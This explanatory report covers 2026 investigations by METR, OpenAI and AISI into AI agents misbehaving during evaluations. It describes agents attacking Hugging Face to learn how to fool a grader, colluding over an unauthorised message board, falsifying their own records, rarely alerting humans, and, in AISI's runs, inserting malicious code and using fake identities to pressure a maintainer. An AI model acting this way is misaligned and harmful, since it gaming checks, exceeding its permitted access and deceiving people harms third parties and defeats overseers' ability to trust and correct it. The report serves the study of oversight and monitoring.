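The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden data without completing the task. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the data the wrong way, so they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that this, more than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%, although METR relied on an AI model for this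 classification and had little time to check it.

OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so they could have passed by submitting the data they had already calculated.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. One that joined in reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

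Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation grew out of training with an official teamwork tool, where helping other agents was rewarded. It later found that agents had also communicated without permission during training. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant in the training run it examined, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

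This is strong evidence that copies of a model will collude without being told to, but it is not evidence of steganography. The messages were in abbreviated English and were not disguised as being about something else, although one agent called the board a "covert mailbox". People with access to the board could read the messages, though often with difficulty.

These agents coordinated by proposing plans, handing out work and vetoing each other's ideas, whereas players in the focal-point experiments had to make the same choice without communicating. METR did notice some signs that the agents shared habits. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense by themselves, perhaps because the agents were copies of similar models doing similar work. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Nobody ever used the earlier mailbox,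 and the idea spread only when other agents saw mailboxes on the board and copied them.

### What the agents tried to hide

At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied were interested in tampering with those records. At least 96 of them, about 7%, falsified a small part. All the cases METR found were obvious small-scale tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in the records OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use different records.

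The agents wanted to deceive the automatic grader and often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. METR found few signs that they wanted to deceive people. The clearest cases included agents attaching harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes.

The agents wrote about all this openly in their chains of thought. They seemed to assume that the grader would look only at their actions, so they had little reason to disguise their thinking. Their openness therefore doesn't show that they were unable to hide it. A model that expected its overseers to read all of its reasoning might behave differently.

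METR's investigation also had to rely on one of the models that had taken part. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. These problems affect the findings on concealment most, since those depend on what the copies reported.

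### AISI's runs on the live internet

Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that these actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts don't establish that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour, because that also depends on how many runs each model had.

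The agents had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. In the XZ Utils case, "Jia Tan" got past the same kind of human check, a maintainer's approval, by becoming a maintainer.

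Deceiving a real person in this way goes beyond most of what METR found. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent dropped it. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. It saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

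The rate was about 8% (10 of 122 runs), though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The 8% figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.01%, because AISI counted whole runs instead of single completions and chose hacking tasks, in which a model has reason to look for ways in. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had also deliberately provided internet access with some safety filters off. The agents had no explicit list of what they must not do online, which AISI named as a possible cause, according to Out-Law.

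A model's rate of misbehaviour can change a great deal with the conditions it runs under. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A model therefore has no single propensity to misbehave, so evaluators have to measure the rate under the conditions in which people will use the model, and again if those conditions change.

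### Misbehaviour that nobody notices

All these observations share a selection problem, because people can count only the misbehaviour they notice. Suppose models commit 100 clumsy violations and 100 well-hidden ones, and overseers notice 90% of the clumsy ones and 2% of the hidden ones. The record will then contain 90 clumsy cases and 2 hidden ones. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that about 98% of misbehaviour is clumsy, when the true figure is 50%.

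The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how likely overseers were to notice a problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing sabotage. If her monitoring would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would catch the model only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 9.5%. Stealth tests help her estimate how much her monitoring would miss.

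Overseers can miss misbehaviour even when it is poorly hidden. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI shut down and replaced the compromised service, then resumed the tests. Its incident leaders did not yet understand the board's significance. Agents set up a new board on 8 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several signs.

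AISI was quicker, noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Cyber Daily reports that it started investigating within an hour. But data transfers reveal only misbehaviour that moves data, so they would not have exposed an assistant that wrote slightly worse training data.

OpenAI also went back through millions of earlier runs with better search methods and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model, and that some of it had earned rewards. Such a search works best for behaviour that investigators already know how to describe, so it can correct the count of familiar misbehaviour but may miss unfamiliar kinds.

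The known cases are still useful evidence of how models misbehave. In most of them, the model was trying to complete a task it had been given. Anthropic found this in ordinary work, and METR and OpenAI found it in a test where many tasks were impossible. In its sabotage scenarios, AISI instead looked for an assistant that resisted changes to a model's values or to itself, and found only refusals. AISI also used models from 2025, so its results are no reassurance about the newer models that misbehaved in July. A follow-up could test whether newer models given an impossible research task report failure or fake a result.

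The cases also show that fairly ordinary monitoring can catch many dangerous actions if developers use it. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The reviewer was available to customers at the time, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

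In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A drop in reported incidents would not by itself mean that models had become better behaved.
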